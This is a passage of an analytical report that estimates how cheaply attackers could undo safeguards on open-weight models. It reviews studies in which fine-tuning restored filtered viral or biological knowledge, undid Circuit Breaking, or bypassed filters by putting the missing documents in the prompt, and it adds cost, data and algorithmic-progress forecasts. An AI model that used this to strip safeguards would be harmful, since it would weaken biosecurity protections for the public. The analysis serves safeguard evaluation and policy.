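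Two papers from autumn 2026 make an estimate possible. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes on data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. On their main measure, recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP (10^18 operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. These figures give a k of about 1.2 to 1.5 between the smallest and largest of the three sizes.

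They had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster with each step, but not by enough to make up for how much further behind filtering had put them. Even so, full recovery at 3 billion parameters cost only $47 to $79. The growth may also be slowing, since the same figures give a k between 0.7 and 1.2 for the range from 650 million to 3 billion parameters alone. Each size had only one training run, so the trend is uncertain.

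In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a lower exponent for filtering and a higher one for a new method. They trained language models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. For some models, they only filtered medical documents out of the training data. For others, they also used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject at regular intervals during pretraining. They then counted the medical tokens each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

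For filtering alone, the count fell slightly with size, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens. With suppression during pretraining it rose from 390,000 to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering needed at the largest size. The loss in general performance was small. Because the cost per token grows in proportion to model size, these counts give the following values of k:

| Safeguard | Model sizes | Implied k | Cost to undo at the largest size |
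|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 150 million to 3 billion | 1.2 to 1.5 | $47 to $79 |
| Filtering medical text (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 0.9 | 0.2 cents |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 0.9 | 0.3 cents |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 1.8 | 4 cents |

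The costs in the last three rows assume the same GPU speed and price as before. They can't be compared with the cost in the first row because the models, the subject and the definition of recovery all differ. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas Glarou and Jaggi trained larger models on more data, which may help explain why their results for filtering disagree.

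Suppression during pretraining has the best exponent so far, but the cost of undoing it starts very low. If k stayed at about 1.8 up to a trillion parameters, undoing it would cost roughly $8,000. That estimate extrapolates to a model nearly a thousand times larger than any in the experiment, and it depends heavily on k. The same calculation gives about $1,300 with k = 1.5 and about $40,000 with k = 2. Even the fitted value of k is approximate, because Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting on their largest model than on the other three.

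The power law also shows how far these methods are from making a safeguard's removal take as much compute as retraining. Developers usually train larger models on more data. If the data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as it did in the DETER experiments, the compute for training from scratch grows with the square of model size. Removing a safeguard with k below 2 therefore takes a shrinking fraction of the training compute as models grow. For the largest DETER model, recovery needed about 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining.

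A forecaster can start from the measured cost of undoing the same kind of safeguard on the largest model available, then extrapolate with the full range of exponents for that kind, which is 0.9 to 1.5 for filtering. A filter that costs $50 to undo at 3 billion parameters would then cost between about $3,200 and $50,000 to undo at 300 billion. Against an attacker with $10,000, the filter would give no protection at the lower cost, and at the higher cost it would last 1.1 years if g = 4.2 or 4.0 years if g = 1.49.

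## Measure what withheld data costs to replace

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives the attacker a second cost to pay. Fine-tuning can restore missing knowledge only if the attacker has something to train on. The filtering costs in the last section covered computing alone, and Maiwald and colleagues note that theirs leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. The full cost is:

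C_undo = cost of computing + cost of data

For published virus genomes, the data costs almost nothing. For laboratory measurements that nobody has released, it could cost far more than the computing.

### How Deep Ignorance removes a subject

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of filtering a language model's training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions, so they could tell what the filter had removed. They aimed to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

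The full filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects, and a program searches every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it judges to be about the unwanted subjects. A paper that mentions pathogens only in passing can stay.

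The filter used less than 1% as much compute as training. For the first 500 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues used only the keyword search and removed every document it flagged, about 8.4% of the total. For the final 50 billion, they filtered one model's data the same way and another's with the full filter, which removed 5.0% of documents instead of 9.4%.

The researchers found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Measuring the missing knowledge took more care, because a model that knows no biology can score 46% on the original WMDP biology test by always picking the longest of the four answers. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they presented each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than guessing.

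The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this training for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, Circuit Breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid it, probably because the knowledge was still in the weights. The same fine-tuning restored nothing in the filtered models.

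Filtering did not stop the models from using material supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker who already has the right documents may therefore need no training run, and an agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with the documents could also read them without a model, so the model helps them less. Adding Circuit Breaking to the filter blocked the use of supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

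O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) add that some dangerous abilities are too useful to remove. Coding skill, for example, helps with cyberattacks, but few developers would sell a model that cannot code.

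### What 300 million tokens cost

The conversion from the last section gives the price of the computing:

- 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP
- 1.2 × 10^19 ÷ 1.2 × 10^18 = about 10 GPU-hours
- 10 × $4 = **about $40**

Maiwald and colleagues instead used the recorded running time to estimate a cost of about $50. Another published estimate is about $200, and several things could explain the difference.

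One is how fast the chips ran. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer Nvidia GPU, or 34 GPU-hours. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for four runs, in which a run that trains all the weights took about 10 GPU-hours. If each run instead took 34 GPU-hours, it would cost $170 at their price of $5 per GPU-hour. The chips would have been working at about 10% of their maximum speed, which is slow but not unusual for a small training run.

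Failed runs could also account for the difference, since an attacker who needed four attempts at $50 each would pay $200. A cost estimate based on the number of steps depends on how many tokens each step processes. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 examples of 2,048 tokens per step. With 8 examples of 512 tokens, as in *A Few Steps Further*, the same 10,000 steps would cost less than $6.

A reasonable range is therefore $40 to $200, which even an amateur with $1,000 could afford. Full recovery could cost more, because the attacks stopped at 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues treat that as enough, but if it was not, a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

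Finer filtering removes more knowledge without making the withheld data much more expensive to replace. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was only about 1/30.

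The 7,000 figure describes how much the model failed to learn in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the right data can make up that loss much faster, so multiplying the cost of undoing a filter by 7,000 would be a mistake. When Glarou and Jaggi tested token filtering, their largest model needed about 230,000 medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one, roughly twice the 100,000 needed after document filtering.

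### What the missing documents cost

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker may lack good data more than computing power. Because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, they suggest that collecting high-quality fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert work.

The $200,000 is a rough guide. It also paid for test questions and for material on chemistry and cybersecurity, so the biology documents alone cost less. But WMDP is a mostly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which could be harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues say the link between the effort spent on such a dataset and the success of fine-tuning on it is not well understood.

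Even the low end of their guess, $20,000 for data, would change the forecast. With computing at $50, data would make up more than 99% of the cost, and the filter would exclude an attacker with $10,000. If that attacker could download a suitable dataset, undoing the filter would cost $50, and the filter would exclude almost nobody.

### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of it

Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text, and it can predict the effects of genetic changes and generate new sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes so that the open model would not spread the ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The filtered model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses, but the missing genomes are public.

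Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used four H100s to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version on publicly available genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses. The model became much better at predicting the sequences it had trained on. On 12 other viruses it improved only slightly, and the result was not statistically distinguishable from that of a control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria.

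The researchers also asked the model to predict a property of a virus that was absent from all its training data. It scored 0.59, while the original model did no better than guessing, which would score 0.5. A small public dataset therefore restored part of the ability, though an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The test may understate what is possible, because the researchers had to shorten the model's input from a million units of sequence to 4,096. They did not test the model's ability to generate sequences.

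*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined the same version of Evo 2 and found that fine-tuning could restore excluded knowledge quickly in some cases, such as between species of the same genus. It also found that the filtered model already contained useful information, and that a simple statistical model could extract some of it from Evo 2's internal activity without fine-tuning Evo 2.

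Black and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so nobody knows what share of the lost ability came back. Maiwald and colleagues could make that comparison with their protein models. On their main measure, filtered models of every size matched unfiltered ones within 1.4 billion tokens of training on the withheld proteins. That is far more data than the 110 genomes, but most of it is also in the public domain.

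Their results also show how much an attacker can do with related data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell largely on those families, so data on one family does not readily replace data on another. However, when they fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on one task involving viruses, so permitted data can evidently replace some of what was withheld.

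### How the price of data falls

Computing gets cheaper every year for everyone, but the price of data need not follow. Let K be the cost of computing, which falls by a factor g each year, and D the cost of data, which falls by a factor h:

**C_undo(t) = K / g^t + D / h^t**

If K is $50 and D is $50,000, computing adds very little to the total cost, and the barrier's lifetime depends on h. Against an attacker with $10,000, the barrier would last 1.1 years if h were 4.2 and would never expire if h were 1. No established estimate of h exists, so a forecaster has to estimate it by considering what could make the particular data cheaper.

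Training may become more data-efficient. If the number of examples an attacker needs halved every year and the price per example stayed the same, h would be 2 and the $50,000 barrier would last 2.3 years.

Larger models may also need fewer examples, but Glarou and Jaggi's experiments and those of Maiwald and colleagues gave conflicting results. The amount of data needed can be very small. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens, equivalent to about 16 documents of the average length in O'Brien's set. But that test measured how well the model predicted medical text, and a model can improve at this partly by picking up vocabulary and style, so answering hard questions may take more data.

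Synthetic data, which a model generates, can supplement a small collection. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the biology documents in two versions, both full of deliberate errors. They hoped training on false information would make the filtered models harder to attack, but it often raised the models' scores on the WMDP test, perhaps because exposure to the subject improved their guesses. If the generating model can already produce accurate text on the withheld subject, an attacker can use it to replace the missing material, which makes the attack a form of distillation.

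Developers can use synthetic data too. Dahlgren and Muhamed compared eleven models and found that Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini resisted tampering best. They suggest that its carefully made synthetic training data may be the reason, though they did not test this.

But a model cannot supply a measurement that no one has made and that it cannot infer. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological AI tools to keep depending on large datasets. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the same report. Finding out how a genetic change alters a virus's behaviour takes samples, equipment and skilled staff. The price of that work depends much more on laboratory costs than on chip prices, so h may be close to 1.

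Even then, the barrier can disappear suddenly. Each attacker has to pay for their own computing, but a dataset needs to be made only once, and after someone publishes or leaks it, anyone can copy it. A forecaster can assign a yearly probability to publication or a leak. If that probability is 10%, the barrier has a 73% chance of lasting three years and a 59% chance of lasting five.

| Missing data | Cost of the data to an attacker | What would end the data barrier |
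|---|---|---|
| Public and organised, such as known virus genomes | Close to zero | It never existed |
| Public but scattered, such as papers on a narrow subject | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars | Cheaper collection, synthetic text or one published dataset |
| Held in a restricted collection | The cost of getting approval by deception, or of theft | A leak or an equivalent public dataset |
| Not yet measured | The cost of the laboratory work | Publication by any laboratory, or a model that can infer the result |

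### Proposals to restrict new biological data

Some researchers want to restrict more biological data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Higher levels cover data that could teach a model increasingly dangerous things, from the general patterns of viral genomes at level 1 to changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse at level 4. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in principle at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

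The controls become stricter with each level. At level 1, data providers would manage and log access. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would submit their code and receive only results that had passed a check. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the system would also keep the weights from leaving, since an attacker with the weights would no longer need the data. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but not for large AI training runs, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect them to be expensive.

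An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Developers now decide for themselves what to leave out. Euronews (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, as saying that the lack of expert guidance leaves some of them "to make their best guess".

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not withdraw the public genomes that Black and colleagues used. It therefore cannot strengthen the safeguard on Evo 2 against that kind of fine-tuning. It could give future models a safeguard that cheaper chips would not weaken, but only if other countries with leading laboratories adopt similar rules, because data published openly in one country is available in all of them.

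The proposal also assumes that models need measurements of what viruses do, not just genetic sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viral variants survive and spread, and that they would have to revise the levels if larger models generalised well from sequence data. Maiwald and colleagues found weak transfer between viral families, which gives the proposal some support, although their largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

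Another approach is to restrict access to the AI models instead of the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a January 2026 framework from NTI|bio, a biosecurity organisation, that would base access to a biological AI model on the model's risk. The two approaches could work together, but a developer who restricts access to a model is no longer releasing its weights to everyone.

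The main objection is that restrictions could slow research during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a 2026 reply from the University of Virginia, points out that the upper levels might have covered much of the early research on the new coronavirus. Scientists shared its first genome on January 10, 2020, and vaccine designers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Bloomfield and colleagues call for exceptions during outbreaks, and the reply says these should work without slow deliberation. But nobody can recall data once it is public, so each exception would permanently end the barrier for the data it released.

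## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

Even a safeguard that nobody could undo lasts only until an attacker can afford to train a comparable model from scratch. How soon that happens depends partly on software progress, the yearly fall in the number of operations needed to train a model with a given capability. The earlier examples used a rate of 4.2, which is based on a threefold fall in this number each year. Other central estimates range from 2.23-fold to about 60-fold a year. A hundredfold fall would take 5.7 years at the lowest rate and 1.1 years at the highest.

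### Catching up with a capability that already exists

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for two quantities. The catch-up rate is how fast the known minimum compute for an existing capability falls. If a developer first reaches a capability with 10^25 FLOP, and someone else reaches it a year later with 10^24, the catch-up rate is tenfold per year. Progress at the frontier is how much further a leading developer can get with the same compute because its methods have improved. To measure it, researchers estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Usually nobody has trained a model that capable with the older methods, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

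The catch-up rate matters more for misuse because the capability that a safeguard withholds already exists, so an attacker only has to match it. The attacker knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can use existing models, such as by training on their outputs. A developer trying to reach something new has fewer such shortcuts. Progress at the frontier affects when new dangerous capabilities appear, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how long a safeguard on an existing capability will last.

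Catch-up estimates include models that learned from other models, so they describe whichever route is cheaper, training from scratch or distillation. A forecaster who computes a separate date for each route may need to use a slower rate of decline for training from scratch.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure the catch-up rate needs three facts about each model: its training compute, its release date and its score on a common scale of capability. The procedure has four steps:

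1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 30 on an index of benchmarks.
2. Go through the models in order of release, and keep each one that reaches the level with less compute than any model before it.
3. Plot the logarithm of their training compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. If the line drops by one power of ten a year, the rate is 10.
4. Repeat this at other levels and combine the results.

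In December 2025, the researcher Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability had fallen, using models released since March 2023. He measured capability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. The median decline across capability levels was 16-fold per year. A weighted mean, which counted levels with better data more heavily, was about 60-fold per year.

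Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About 7.5 months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, an 11-fold reduction. At that pace, the requirement would fall 47-fold in a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as many tokens on the same index, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training.

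The method is weak because each line depends on a handful of models. In Scher's main analysis, the capability level with the most models on its line, eight, gave a rate of 8.6. A level with seven gave 210, and one with six gave about 30,000. Since the method keeps only the models that used the least compute, a single compute estimate that is far too low can set the trend. Such errors raised an early version of Scher's result to about 200.

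An inefficient first model has a similar effect. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, after a very large training run. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. A week of research progress can't explain the difference. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a more extreme example in a February 2026 review of the evidence. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

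### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to assume a formula that links capability, compute and time, and to fit it to all the models at once. Ho and colleagues used this one in 2025:

S = k × log₁₀(F) + b

S is a model's capability score and F its training compute. The slope k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the model's software. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. A new model can then reach the old score with less compute, and setting the two scores equal gives the yearly rate:

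**g = 10^(Δb/k)**

If b rises by 8 points a year, g is 10 when k is 8 but only 3.2 when k is 16. An accurate g therefore requires an accurate slope, k, which has to be estimated from a family of models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. Few developers publish such families. Ho and colleagues estimated k from 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama, and they attribute much of the uncertainty in their result to this estimate.

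A fitted model uses more of the data than a line through the models that needed the least compute, but its estimates will be wrong if its formula is wrong. In a 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that software quality depends only on the date, which implies that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, though some clearly have better ones. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work.

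Both methods are limited by missing data. Developers of closed models rarely disclose training compute, so the analysis leaves out many leading models. They disclose even less about compute for post-training, the stage after pretraining in which they teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Post-training has produced large gains. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models were roughly ten times more efficient on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

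### The estimates side by side

The table includes a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who also fitted a statistical model. The table's last column shows how long the compute requirement would take to fall 100-fold. If chip prices stayed constant, a $1 million cost barrier would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for that long.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly rate | Range | Time for a 100-fold fall |
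|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pretraining only) | Mainly a statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 4.2 years |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%) | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct method | Line through the cheapest models | 10 | 2 to 400 (spread of results) | 2.0 years |
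| Scher, December 2025, median | Line through the cheapest models | 16 | 2 to 30,000 (spread of results) | 1.7 years |
| Scher, December 2025, weighted mean | Line through the cheapest models | About 60 | Same data as the median | 1.1 years |
| Scher, overall view | Judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 1.5 years |
| Anson Ho, February 2026, overall view | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.0 years |

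The estimates disagree partly because they cover different things. The 2024 estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023 and leaves out post-training, whereas Scher's covers the years in which reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues' main 2025 result leaves out the distilled models they could identify, although including them changed the result little.

The evidence that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold each year is stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. One comparison in the Epoch AI review avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had several years earlier, but it scores much higher on a test of general knowledge. The review uses the relationship between compute and scores on that test to estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

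These estimates all track general ability rather than a dangerous capability. The compute needed for a narrow subject such as virology could fall faster or slower.

### Objections to the highest estimate

One critic of Scher's analysis argued that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were producing the high rates. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still considered this a large change for two data points, and proposed separate rates for catching up with wasteful and efficient models. Separate rates would help with a safeguard because the forecaster knows which model the safeguard protects. If the developer trained that model efficiently, attackers have less waste to eliminate and may take longer to catch up.

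The critic also thought the results varied too widely for any average to mean much. Even when Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the rates ranged from 1.15 to about 19,400 across capability levels. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number, but pointed out that most of the results were well above the older estimate of 3. In the main analysis, the rate was above 10 at nine of the twelve capability levels that had one.

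Benchmarks may exaggerate progress, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both points. These problems would make the measured rate too high, since a newer and cheaper model might match an older one on the index but not at real work.

The disagreement most relevant to misuse is about running costs. Reasoning models partly replace training compute with compute spent on each answer. Scher considered this a minor problem because attackers can usually afford the answers, and cited a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that running costs matter for the hardest tasks that models can usefully do. A forecaster can settle this for each case by adding the cost of running the model to the cost of training it.

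Scher also made a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model that scored 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with a range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. These forecasts imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 20 and 13 a year, respectively, so the two disagreed more about how to interpret the rate than about its size.

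The date has passed, and apparently no one has published a result. A proper check would need the training compute of the most likely candidate models and their scores on the 2025 version of the index. Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

### Why a small budget may gain less

A software improvement can save a larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training LSTMs and Transformers at many scales. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer is the design behind today's language models. According to the Epoch AI review, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

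Between those two points, the gain grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.42, so a tenfold larger run multiplies it by about 2.6. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the gain from all the changes since the LSTM is more than 20,000-fold, or an average of 2.23 times a year. Most of it comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. The extrapolation spans five powers of ten, because the largest experimental runs used about 10^18 FLOP.

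This matters because published rates mostly describe large models. At the price and speed assumed earlier for an H100, $10,000 buys about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The decline may also slow while a safeguard is in use, because as the compute needed for a capability falls, each new method has to work at a smaller scale, where scale-dependent methods save less.

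*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how the measured fall in compute depends on the scale at which it is measured. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. But if the company used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, and its old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the factor would be 2.5. The larger figure includes a benefit of scaling up that an attacker on a fixed budget would not get.

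Small training runs can still become much cheaper. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on short sequences of words. This roughly sixfold cut was proportionally larger than all earlier improvements since 2025 combined. But the contest rewards better prediction of ordinary text, and a trick that improves such prediction may not make a model more useful for anything else.

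### How much comes from better data

Scale dependence alone does not account for the fastest estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a roughly millionfold gain between them. The Epoch AI review suggests that design changes are unlikely to explain so much and that most of the gain came from data. Developers once trained on loosely selected web pages but now filter heavily and add synthetic text aimed at particular skills. The review also notes that capabilities improved in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

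Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured separately how much better data and better training recipes reduced the compute needed for a fixed capability from 2019 to 2025. For each of those years, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44 times.

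Over six years, that is only about 1.9 times a year. This fits the idea that small budgets gain less, since a run of 10^19 FLOP is small, costing about $33 at the earlier prices. But the experiment leaves out post-training and synthetic data, so it understates what a small developer could achieve using every public method.

Better data may also help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. If so, better data would partly make up for the gains from scale that a developer with a small budget misses. Public text collections are also free to download, so an attacker can benefit from years of other people's filtering.

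For an attacker with $10,000 or less who trains without help from existing models, a rate of 2 to 3 is therefore a more reasonable starting point than 10. At a rate of 2, the compute needed falls 100-fold in 6.6 years. The higher rates remain relevant because few attackers would train without that help.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss since February 2026

All these estimates predate an apparent acceleration at the leading companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, measured by pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have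 a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic followed with its own record, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that its loss has also fallen over time.

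Loss falls when a developer uses compute more efficiently, but also when it uses more compute, so a sevenfold increase in the speed at which loss falls does not mean that software progress is seven times as fast. Suppose a new model performs as if its developer had used 50 times as much compute with the old methods. The developer might have used 5 times as much compute and become 10 times as efficient, or used 50 times as much with no gain in efficiency. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, which cannot separate these cases. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

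The slow period before February 2026 may be more unusual than the fast one that followed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, using computing power that was already available. If so, the steep fall is partly a one-time recovery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

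A rough calculation also supports this account. If OpenAI's training compute had grown 5-fold a year and its efficiency 3-fold before 2026, the combined growth would have been 15-fold a year. Loss falls roughly in line with the logarithm of that combined factor, so for loss to fall seven times as fast, the combined growth would have to be 15^7, or about 170 million-fold a year. That is not credible, so OpenAI's pretraining had probably been improving much more slowly than 15-fold a year before 2026, unless the chart is misleading.

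The chart is open to doubt for three reasons. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changes the average loss per token unless the figures are corrected. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that newer models may look better because their developers train them on more code. Ivanov tested this last concern on 19 open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that using web text or other material instead of code barely changed the results. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models could behave differently.

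Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same loss still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall, so a forecast based on loss alone would miss about half of the progress.

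The acceleration matters to a safeguard only once it reaches attackers. OpenAI's new methods are not public, so they do not immediately make it cheaper for anyone else to train a model. They could do so later through publication, imitation or the release of a model that others can learn from. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly produced by AI, could come as early as 2027. Until someone publishes loss together with training compute, a forecaster has little basis for raising the central rate, but good reason to include a fast case in which the compute needed falls 50-fold a year.

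## How fast the price of compute falls

Training becomes cheaper for an attacker as software progress reduces the number of operations needed and as the price of each operation falls. The yearly price declines used so far, by factors of 1.4 and 1.49, are based on what companies pay to buy chips. Most attackers would rent chips instead, and rental prices rose for much of 2026.

### Chip performance per dollar

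Epoch AI calculated the figure of 1.49 from sales of 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. The 90% range for the yearly gain is 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. The H100 got only slightly cheaper, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so buyers gained mainly by moving to newer chips. Over two years, the price of an operation falls by a factor of 1.12 at the slower rate and by a factor of 4 at the faster one.

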